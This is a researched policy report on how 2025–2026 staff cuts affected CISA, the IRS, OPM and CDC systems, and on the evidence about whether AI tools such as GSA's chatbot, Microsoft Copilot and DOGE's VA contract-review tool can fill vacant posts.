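In January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. In March, DHS ended an arrangement that had let companies and officials discuss security weaknesses in private. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that the working groups that relied on it had also stopped. DHS Secretary Kristi Noem promised a replacement with more participants. Geller's *CISA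 is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) reports that CISA was still setting up the replacement in September 2026.

In early 2025, CISA also canceled contracts that supplied some of its red team specialists, who imitate real attackers to test an organization's defenses. It denied laying off its own red team and said it was removing duplication.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list was nearly interrupted in April 2025. The list gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that companies, hospitals and governments can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to these entries. Security teams around the world rely on the list, which MITRE runs under a single contract with CISA. On April 15, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months just in time,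 and the list stayed online. A CISA official later blamed a problem with contract administration and said there had been no shortage of money.

### Requested and enacted budgets

Congress gave CISA more than the administration requested, as it did with NIST. The budget figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
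|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 2,873 | 2,378 | 2,605 | 2,487 |
| Funded positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | No final figure | 2,865 |

The administration wanted to cut about $495 million for 2026, and Congress agreed to $268 million. In a statement accompanying the bill, lawmakers told CISA to keep at least ten regional offices, a dedicated adviser for every state and enough staff to carry out its legal duties. They also set aside $39.6 million for election security, including the center that CISA had stopped supporting. Another $20 million for filling critical posts would be split equally among five programs, including threat hunting and vulnerability management, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

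Negotiators published these terms in January 2026, but a dispute over immigration enforcement delayed the money until April 30. DHS was shut down for the last two and a half months of that time.

Reports of the 2027 request give very different figures for the cut. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting $707 million from programs but adding money elsewhere, for a net cut of about $360 million. Roughly $300 million of the added money would come, along with staff, from a DHS office that works on weapons of mass destruction. The request is $118 million below what Congress enacted for 2026, but excluding the transferred money, CISA's existing work would lose more than $400 million, or about 16 percent.

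The request would end the election security program and close the stakeholder engagement division. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would remove 71 field advisers and cut penetration tests by about 60 percent, or 240 tests, which implies that CISA now does roughly 400. It would cut spending by 75 percent on sensors that detect intruders on infrastructure companies' networks, which CISA said better technology would allow. It would add 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior, and 137 "critical positions." Congress was still working on 2027 funding in November.

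### Had CISA strayed from its mission?

The administration's objections to CISA began with the agency's work on elections. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 after Krebs publicly affirmed that the presidential vote had been secure. CISA had also worked with social media companies to address false claims about voting. Many Republicans saw this as censorship of conservatives, and Noem said the agency had acted as a "ministry of truth," according to MeriTalk.

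A broader argument is that CISA had taken on too much. In *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, Gottumukkala (2026) said CISA was returning to the purpose Congress gave it in 2018 and would have a more skilled but not larger workforce. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, told him that CISA was "doing more with less."

The complaint about elections explains very little of the proposed cut. The election security program had 14 positions and cost about $40 million, while the 2026 request would have removed 1,083 positions. CISA also has a legal duty to protect election systems as part of the country's critical infrastructure, and Congress has kept funding that work.

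The broader argument fits the budget requests better than it fits the staff departures. The 2026 request spared most of the cybersecurity division but cut outreach deeply, and the administration wanted states to take over bomb prevention and school safety. But CISA did not choose most of the people who left. It lost threat hunters and regional advisers, whose work is close to the core of its mission, and a year later the administration was trying to replace them.

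### How AI changes the need for staff

AI models can now search large amounts of code for flaws and write programs that exploit them, at little cost. In the British AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, frontier models broke into simulated company networks unaided. AI may also account for some of the rise in vulnerability reports to NIST in early 2026.

Each report adds to analysts' work. Once a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison faster. Agencies have typically had two or three weeks to fix a flaw after CISA adds it to its catalog, which is too long if attackers can write a working exploit within a day.

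AI can also help defenders by sorting reports, finding flaws before attackers do and suggesting fixes. A large bank's security staff can use these tools, but a small water utility may have one IT employee and equipment it cannot switch off to update. The utility needs someone to explain which fix matters most and what to do until the fix can be installed, which is the job of CISA's regional advisers.

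Some equipment no longer gets patches. In February 2026 CISA ordered agencies to deal with outdated devices at the edge of their networks, where attackers can reach them directly. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported in September that Andersen had named AI as a threat alongside outdated technology and the government's own past mistakes. He called the backlog of old systems "overwhelming." More staff at CISA could help agencies decide what to replace first, but agencies would still need money for the replacements.

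### Measuring the effect of the cuts

CISA reports much more about its activity than about its results. Gottumukkala told Congress in February 2026 that the agency had added 257 flaws to its catalog since Trump took office, or about 4.6 a week. Between then and late March, it added nearly six a week, bringing the total to 292, even though a shutdown kept about 60 percent of its staff from working for most of that time.

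This suggests that CISA protected its most urgent work, but the catalog is a poor measure of the agency's capacity because a small team can maintain it and its growth depends largely on how many flaws attackers exploit. Better measures would include how long CISA takes to respond to an incident, how many victims it warns in time, and how long organizations wait for a penetration test. Gottumukkala gave none of these figures and no comparison with earlier years.

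The shutdown also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the 2025 departures. CISA told Congress in March that it had delayed security assessments, training and exercises because of the shutdown. It had also paused work on a rule that will require infrastructure companies to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule should eventually provide better data on attacks, but CISA was still finalizing it in September.

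In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to study how the cuts had affected CISA's programs and infrastructure operators. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), said that "little is known" about the impact or CISA's plans to replace the lost skills.

### Rehiring without a director

Andersen, who became acting director in February 2026, soon planned to recruit nearly 330 people for critical posts, according to MeriTalk. In late June Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem, promised to refill about 600 jobs. By September CISA had chosen about 250 people, who were waiting for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that operational teams and regional staff would come first.

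If all 250 join and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about three quarters of the staff it had in January 2025. With 600 new employees, it would have about 85 percent. Capacity will probably recover more slowly than headcount, because new employees also have to win companies' trust.

The 2027 budget request conflicts less with Mullin's promise than its cuts suggest. It would eliminate 867 positions, but many of them are vacant. The 2,865 that would remain are 580 more than the number of people CISA employed in March, although staff transferred from the weapons office would fill some of those. Mullin also told Congress that the budget could support up to 3,400 staff but that CISA might need fewer, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. The 3,400 figure does not match the 2,865 positions in the request.

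Mullin said the rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a director, according to MeriTalk. CISA has had no confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months without a vote, and Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir, on November 9.

At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised the committee an analysis of CISA's gaps, Matishak (2026) reports in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*. But he avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities, Geller (2026) reports in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. He also denied that the Capitol had come under attack on January 6, 2021.

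Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold delays a vote but does not prevent one. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in early January, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again, this time to a Senate controlled by Democrats.

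## What audits and staff surveys show about government systems

The 2025 tax filing season went about as well as the one before it, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took longer to process paper returns after thousands of employees left that summer. Auditors also warned that a health insurance system for postal workers could fail. The evidence that staff losses stalled a disease tracking system is weaker because it came from a former employee rather than an audit.

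### How many people left the IRS

GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) reports that 17 percent of the IRS workforce left in 2025 through deferred resignation, early retirement or buyouts. The earlier *Snapshot Report* (2025) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for the IRS, put the loss at a quarter by May 2025, which would have reduced the workforce from roughly 103,000 to 77,428, according to FedScoop.

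The later figure is lower because GAO counted fewer kinds of departure. TIGTA counted everyone who had accepted an offer to leave, although many were still at work or on paid leave, and nearly 300 people whose layoff notices the IRS later canceled. GAO counted only people who had left by December, and it excluded anyone who had quit or retired without an incentive. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) gives the most complete total, 31,273 departures by January 2026. New hires reduced the net loss to 28 percent.

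Counts of IT staff vary for similar reasons.

| Group | Source and date | Number | Share | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | TIGTA, May 2025 | Over 25,000 | 25% | All departures, accepted offers and layoff notices |
| All staff | GAO, December 2025 | 17,047 | 17% | People who had left with an incentive |
| All staff | TIGTA, January 2026 | 31,273 | 30% | All departures and accepted offers |
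| IT staff | GAO, September 2025 | 1,480 | 17% | People who had left by any route |
| IT staff | TIGTA, January 2026 | 2,497 | 29% | All departures and accepted offers |
| IT staff | TIGTA, January 2026 | 3,640 | 42% | The same, plus 1,143 people moved to another IRS office |

The IRS's chief information officer said the agency had lost about 40 percent of its IT staff, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). That is close to TIGTA's 42 percent, so he was probably including people who had moved from the IT department to other parts of the IRS, which can still call on them. The best estimate of the share who left the IRS altogether is 29 percent.

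The Treasury, which decided who could take deferred resignation offers, did little to control who left the IRS. It refused nobody the first offer and refused the second to only nine filing season employees. By August 2025 the IRS had found possible gaps in critical expertise in 16 areas, including IT, and it then canceled 565 agreements to leave. In Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*, a GAO official said that senior IT staff were hard to replace and that junior colleagues were doing the senior staff's work.

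### The filing season and its aftermath

The IRS processed about 172 million returns during the 2025 filing season, 1.1 percent more than in 2024. Paper returns took an average of 16 days, down from 20 in 2024 but above the target of 13. Staff answered 8.9 million phone calls, about the same as in 2024. But roughly 400,000 more callers got a busy signal, which officials blamed partly on outages and partly on a new phone system that counts calls differently.

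These results provide little evidence about the effect of the departures, because most of the people who process returns and answer calls had not left yet. The IRS required those who accepted deferred resignation to work until May 15 or June 30, depending on which offer they took. Only 14 of the 7,315 probationary employees it fired worked on the filing season.

By the end of September 2025, the IRS was taking 36 days to process paper returns, compared with 27 a year earlier and 15 in 2019. IRS officials told GAO that the loss of experienced staff had contributed to the delay. However, heavy overtime helped reduce the backlog of taxpayer letters to 6.3 million, from 6.6 million a year earlier.

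The government shutdown that autumn then made matters worse by sending home more than 70 percent of the staff who process returns. By December 2025, about 294,000 individual paper returns were waiting, up from 52,000 a year earlier. Figures from after the shutdown began reflect both the shutdown and the departures, whose effects cannot be separated.

For the 2026 filing season, the IRS required 1,173 employees from other units to move to taxpayer services, mostly to answer phones. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that more than half of them came from the top three grades of the regular pay scale, which include many specialists. They kept their salaries while doing work that usually pays far less. The assignments were due to end in June, but the IRS extended most of them by 120 days. The specialists' usual work presumably suffered, and TIGTA is studying that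 separately.

### Which IRS technology projects slipped

The IRS spent $1.5 billion on modernization in fiscal year 2024 and paused the work in March 2025. GAO reported on what happened to the projects meant to help with filing and customer service.

| Project | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scanning paper returns and letters | Contract ended in May, and a temporary one covered the work until September |
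| Giving phone staff quicker access to taxpayers' information | Pilot put on hold, then resumed by December |
| New scheduling system for phone staff | Put on hold, then resumed by December |
| Online taxpayer accounts | Some features postponed, direct deposit moved up |
| Clearer letters to taxpayers | 526 redesigned |
| Uploading documents online | Continued, with nearly 1.1 million submissions |

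IRS officials said they had paused projects to see which ones fitted the new administration's goals. Staff losses were not the main cause of the pause. In March 2025 most of the departing IT employees had not yet left, and the IRS had just disbanded the office that ran the program. Much of the work was paid for with the $79.4 billion Congress gave the IRS in 2022, but Congress had since taken back or blocked over half of that money.

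The departures probably did more damage to preparations for the 2026 filing season. In December 2025 an internal IRS report found that critical technology would not be ready when the season opened in late January. Some systems for scanning and processing paper would not arrive until February and March, so the IRS planned to rely on outside vendors. According to its internal reports, the agency had lost expertise when IT staff left, just as a new tax law was adding to the remaining staff's work. In the unit that detects identity theft and refund fraud, junior employees were covering for senior ones who had resigned.

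GAO published its findings a month before the April 2026 filing deadline, so they cover the preparations but not the results. The IRS also has less capacity for new AI projects, since one research unit alone lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part-time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The disease tracking system

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives health departments free software called NBS for investigating and reporting cases of diseases such as hepatitis and tuberculosis. It dates from 2003, and between 20 and 25 states and other jurisdictions use it. The Digital Service was helping the CDC replace it with a modern version when the cuts began.

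The claim that this work stalled comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Shrinking tech team endangers a nationwide disease tracking system at CDC* (2025). Itir Cole, who had just resigned from the Digital Service, said the team had shrunk from around 20 people to a handful and that the project had probably stalled, if not ended. She told MeriTalk that those who remained were "probably just enough people to keep the lights on." The CDC replied that it was still bringing in the first states, with help from DOGE staff. The following year, Nextgov/FCW reported the stall as fact and attributed it to the loss of technologists.

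The project continued. On May 6, 2025, the US Virgin Islands became the second jurisdiction to use the new version, according to *U.S. Virgin Islands launches modernized disease surveillance system to transform public health* (Cranford, 2025). The CDC released an update that August, and its *Revision history* shows that a contractor was writing instructions for the next one in April 2026. The CDC also awarded a four-year contract to support the software, according to *CDC awards $16M National Electronic Disease Surveillance System (NEDSS) Base System (NBS)* (G2Xchange Health, 2026). Cole knew the team well and may still have been right that progress would slow, but she was predicting what would happen after she left.

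GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) describes how the CDC tracks emerging diseases but does not evaluate how complete or capable the agency's systems are. Outside researchers found that nearly half of CDC databases were not up to date, according to The Independent's *Nearly half of CDC databases aren’t being updated as experts sound alarm*. The health department called such changes routine. The study covered data the CDC publishes, so it does not show whether the new NBS software is late.

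### The postal health benefits program

The warning about postal workers' insurance is much better supported by the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Postal Service Health Benefits Program* (2025). OPM launched the program in January 2025 for about 1.7 million postal employees, retirees and family members. A central data platform checks who is eligible and passes enrollments to insurers.

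OPM had planned to take over the platform from a contractor in April 2025. The office responsible needed at least 11 skilled people for this and its other work but had only seven. The hiring freeze stopped it from filling the other four posts, including one for which a candidate had already accepted an offer. Four of the seven then took deferred resignation. OPM lent the office two IT specialists from another team, but they also took deferred resignation.

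OPM also lost extra funding for the program in March 2025, when Congress passed a budget that left it out, and OPM had no contingency plan. The inspector general warned that the platform could stop working, which would prevent people from enrolling online. OPM could have exempted these jobs from both the freeze and the resignation offer.

OPM replied that it had reassigned staff and found savings to keep the program going, but the inspector general noted that OPM had supplied no evidence of this. The inspector general's office lists all three of the audit's recommendations as open. The audit is good evidence of a dangerous staff shortage in spring 2025, but the failure it describes was a risk and had not happened.

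### What federal employees reported

Employees often notice problems before auditors do, but the government did not run its main staff survey, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, in 2025. About 500,000 people normally answer it. OPM canceled the survey that August, and Kupor said the agency was revising it to remove questions added under Biden, according to E&E News' *Trump cancels federal employee survey*.

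The Partnership for Public Service ran a substitute for the official federal employee survey in November and December 2025. About 11,000 people responded, roughly half a percent of the workforce, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. The substitute had 23 questions, compared with 90 core questions in the 2024 official survey. Most of the 23 came from earlier official surveys, but a few new ones covered AI and whether services had changed since the previous year, according to an article reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians.

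The Partnership for Public Service did not have OPM's staff lists, so its survey has no response rate comparable to the official survey's. The Partnership warns against comparing its results directly with earlier years, so it is hard to say how far morale fell. Some results are so extreme that sampling problems are unlikely to explain them entirely. At the Department of Health and Human Services, for example, only 2.6 percent of respondents felt that Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his team motivated the workforce.

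A second survey, reported in *Changes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Johnson, Harduar Morano and colleagues, 2026), covered 624 current and former CDC workers between February and April 2026. Ninety-four percent said that changes under the administration had left their unit unable to fully achieve its mission. Half had worked at the CDC for more than ten years, so they were well placed to judge. But the researchers, two of them former CDC employees, recruited people mainly by word of mouth and through a public link, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to respond. The survey also has no response rate. Few respondents can have been technologists, since IT, human resources and other support jobs together made up 12 percent of the sample.

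The gap in official data will be hard to close. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, July 2026) directed agencies to run their own surveys from then on. OPM argued that the central survey was expensive and of little use to managers, and that a common set of questions would preserve government-wide trends. Even if it does, there will be no official results for 2025, when most of the departures happened.

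### Why systems kept running

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said there had been no major system disruptions "across the board," and the audits of the IRS and the postal program are consistent with that. His statement would be true even if several individual systems had failed, and he told Nextgov/FCW that the full effect remained to be seen.

A system can run for months with hardly anyone maintaining it, because software does not wear out. It usually fails when something around it changes, such as a tax law, the number of users or attackers' methods. Technologists spend much of their time preparing for such changes, so when they leave, upgrades are the first work to fall behind. An outage may not happen until the next big change, and by then it may be hard to trace to the departures.

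A neglected system can take years to fail, as happened earlier with NBS. Texas had not updated its copy for years, and the system kept working until the pandemic, when it could not keep up with incoming test results. The state ended up with a backlog of about 350,000 tests.

Managers can also postpone the effects of losing staff. The IRS used overtime, outside vendors and staff from other units to keep processing tax returns. OPM borrowed specialists for the postal platform. These measures protect public-facing services by delaying less urgent work, and they become harder to sustain the longer posts stay empty.

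### What audits miss

Audits are published well after the period they cover. GAO's performance figures for the IRS mostly stop in September 2025, and GAO published them almost six months later. Auditors also depend on what agencies record. TIGTA did not independently check the IRS's staffing data, and in 2025 the IRS suspended its annual estimate of how many people each division needed, so there was no current target to measure a shortage against.

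Work that an agency never starts is the hardest loss to detect, because auditors usually compare a service with its target or with the previous year, and an unstarted project has neither. OPM, for example, had hoped to extend the postal enrollment system to all federal employees and retirees, about 6.5 million people including their families. This would help it find people enrolled who are not entitled to coverage. OPM estimates that improper payments in the wider program can reach $1 billion a year. If the small team that remains can only keep the postal system running, those payments will continue, with no outage or missed deadline for an auditor to find.

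## What trials and deployments show about AI replacing departed staff

Officials have argued since early 2025 that AI can reduce the work that depleted teams leave undone. Their argument combines three increasingly strong claims, which need different evidence. The first is that AI makes the remaining staff faster. The second is that it can take over the tasks of people who have left. The third is that it can replace the judgment needed to oversee technology, for example in deciding which contracts an agency can do without.

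### Who made each claim

In February 2025, Thomas Shedd, the new head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, told staff that the agency's acting administrator, Stephen Ehikian, was pursuing an "AI-first strategy," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*. The plans included "AI coding agents" for every agency. Shedd thought AI could automate much of the work of his own organization and the wider government, particularly in finance. GSA closed 18F within weeks. In March, DOGE officials proposed consolidating the department that handles veterans' benefit claims by relying more on AI, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica.

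Officials have since made more modest claims, even though AI models have improved greatly. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said in April 2026 that the aim was to "not replace people" but to free them from low-value work (Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*, 2026). He acknowledged that GSA had lost staff but said the losses had not slowed the agency down. Brian Peltier, who heads technology at the Social Security Administration, expects AI to handle routine transactions so that employees have more time for people who need help in person (GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*). At OPM, Kupor's argument that the cost of services matters more than headcount does not depend on AI.

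The change may be partly tactical. Lynch said in June 2026 that employees had suggested ways to save time because GSA presented AI as a help to them rather than a threat to their jobs, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

No official appears to have claimed publicly that AI could replace expert judgment. DOGE came closest to acting on that idea when it used AI to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation.

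### Hours saved at GSA

GSA gives its employees a chatbot called GSAi and has expanded it into USAi, a platform where more than 25 agencies can try AI tools. GSA (2025) lists uses such as drafting documents and code, summarizing meeting notes and looking up policies. Ehikian said in July 2025 that about half of GSA's employees used the chatbot every day, according to Government Executive (2025). A year later, Lynch said roughly 70 percent used AI regularly, up from 15 percent when Trump took office.

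Usage figures don't measure how much work the chatbot does, so GSA also counts hours saved. Ehikian reported more than 300,000 hours saved in the first half of 2025, but FedScoop reports that this figure came from the agency's automation systems. Those include robotic process automation, which agencies used long before chatbots to repeat fixed steps such as copying data between forms.

In April 2026 Lynch said GSA had "identified" ways to save about 400,000 hours. In June he said GSA had "been able to unlock" the same number, so it is unclear how many hours it had saved. He credited another 500,000 hours to employees who had pointed out tasks that GSA could drop or simplify, which does not necessarily require AI.

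The government pays a full-time employee for 2,080 hours a year. If the 400,000 hours are a yearly figure, they equal the time of about 190 full-time employees, or 1.4 percent of a workforce of 13,400. That would be a useful gain, but the figure is GSA's own estimate, and the saved time matters only if employees spend it on other work.

### British trials of an AI assistant

No American agency appears to have published a trial in 2026 that compared employees with and without AI. The best government evidence comes from Britain, where in the last three months of 2024, 20,000 officials in 12 organizations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

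That average comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered. Each chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour," and the researchers used the midpoint. Respondents could not reliably know how long the same work would have taken without Copilot, and the Government Digital Service itself urged caution about what such figures mean in practice.

Even if the figure is accurate, 26 minutes is only about 6 percent of a working day. The US government lost a tenth of its staff in 2025, and a team that shrinks by that much needs everyone left to do 11 percent more to get the same work done.

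Britain's business department took part in the trial with 1,000 licenses and ran its own, more skeptical evaluation. About 70 percent of its license holders were volunteers, and it chose the rest at random. It asked all of them to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries. If someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done a task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time as lost instead of saved. This adjustment reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours.

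*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) also describes a test in which evaluators watched six people work with Copilot and five work without it. A colleague then marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
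| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that differences in skill could explain some of these results. Still, time saved is a poor measure on its own, because Copilot users finished the slides much faster but made far more mistakes on them.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a main aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the finding doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users spent the time they saved on higher-value work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

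### How much faster programmers work

Software development is one of the most advanced uses of AI, so programmers are a better test of what it can do for technical staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review.

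The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimated that AI had raised each developer's output by 46 percent. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

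Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and the federal systems most in need of replacement are older still, so agencies might gain even less from using AI on them.

The extra code also doubled reviewers' workload. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though a count of reversals misses many defects.

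*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made up to 180 percent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software. The paper also found more new apps across four app marketplaces but no rise in total use.

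They attribute the difference to steps people still carry out, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value this far below 1 means more of one adds little without more of the other.

An example with equal weights shows how strong this limit is. At an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI's contribution and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1, and it rises only to about 1.26 as A grows without bound while H stays at 1. An agency that adds AI after losing its reviewers also has a lower H, which can cancel out the gain.

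The data in both studies end in the first half of 2026. Models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the gains in writing code may already be larger. Models could also take over more of the reviewing and testing, which would make that work less of a limit. Neither study covers government software, where security approvals and procurement rules add further steps.

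### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

Trump's February 2025 order led to a 30-day review of all of the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) contracts, which number about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience in health care or government, built a tool for the review. He started on March 17 and wrote the first version the next day with AI's help. The tool flagged contracts as "munchable," his label for those the VA could cancel.

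ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts in AI and procurement. The tool worked in two steps:

1. It gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words, and asked for details such as the contract number and total value.
2. It gave the model the same opening pages again and asked whether the contract was munchable.

The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programs, "soft services," and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. The model also had to consider whether prices were reasonable, with no information about what the government normally pays. The instructions did not define diversity programs or a "necessary consultant," or explain which contracts the law requires.

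In the first step, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Contracts often mention several sums, and the model picked the wrong ones. Lavingia did not need AI for this step, because the correct values were in public databases.

Errors in the second step were more serious. The model flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. Yet the opening instructions, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, were to spare IT infrastructure that directly supported such care. The model failed to find the relevant details in another contract and classified the work as administrative, but the contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

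The model also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work. Lavingia acknowledged that the VA could not hire people to do it because of the hiring freeze. When he and his colleagues revised the model's instructions to fix past mistakes, they corrected only cases where it had failed to flag a contract.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about current AI. Lavingia used an older model because the VA already had a contract for it, and OpenAI already had models in 2025 that could read more than 50 times as much text. A current model that read each contract in full would probably have recognized the ceiling lifts. But it could not tell from the contract alone whether a given hospital had employees who could take over the maintenance. Somebody would have to give the model that information or access to it.

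In its defense, the VA says that people made the final decisions. Its press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff checked proposed cancellations several times. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," and said that VA staff had corrected the values that were wrong.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them among the nearly 600 that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since DOGE had started targeting VA contracts before Lavingia arrived.

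The people who reviewed the AI's list probably missed many errors if they worked under limits like those from earlier in 2025. At that time, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited such justifications to 255 characters. ProPublica reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

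### Work that still needs staff

An AI model can do little for an agency without access to the agency's systems. Someone has to decide which records the model may read or change, arrange the security approval and watch for misuse. Unclear rules can lead staff to underuse a tool the agency has already bought. Some British officials used Copilot less than they could have because they were unsure whether their information was too sensitive for it.

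Staff also need to know the program well enough to tell the model what matters. Some of that knowledge is in manuals a model can read. The rest, such as why an earlier project failed or which office ignores the official procedure, is often known only to people who may have left. British legal and policy staff, whose work depends heavily on context and exact wording, found Copilot less useful than colleagues in human resources and communications did.

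Officials remain legally responsible for an agency's decisions, even if a model drafts the explanation. An agency that cancels a contract or denies a benefit may have to defend that decision before an auditor or a court, and it needs an employee who can explain the reasons.

Checking AI output may be the hardest of these jobs to staff. In the British business department, 22 percent of diary respondents noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, and others may have missed it. Checking takes expertise, so an agency that has lost its senior engineers may have to rely on junior ones to find mistakes in code they could not have written.

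GSA's plans suggest that AI has not removed its need for people. In 2026, a year after shutting down 18F, GSA asked senior leaders which technology problems they lacked the staff to solve. It then chose 30 employees to work on five of those problems in addition to their normal jobs. Lynch compared the group to an "internal McKinsey consulting group."

The Treasury has also lost nearly 2,200 employees in the IT management job series since Trump took office. It was recruiting IT staff again in November 2026 while promoting AI across the department, according to *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026). Colleen Heller-Stein, the official in charge of the department's shared services, stressed that people had to stay involved in AI's work.

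### Has AI filled a vacant post?

To show that AI had filled a post, an agency would have to list the departed employee's tasks, identify who or what does each one now, and compare the quality of the service before and after. No agency appears to have published such a comparison.

In November 2025, after heavy staff losses, the IRS was introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in its chief counsel's office, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers resolve disputes, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agents summarize and search case files but may not make final decisions or pay out money, according to Briefly's *IRS deploys AI agents*, a summary of the Axios story. Having agents do these tasks should save time, but the tasks are only part of a lawyer's or appeals officer's job.

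The IRS also offers the public live chat and automated chatbots. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers from these services could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. The IRS might then have to spend staff time correcting those returns.

Social Security's national phone line comes closest to replacing staff with automation. Its new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). Over the first nine months of that year, the number of employees available to take calls fell 13 percent, from about 4,700 to just over 4,000.

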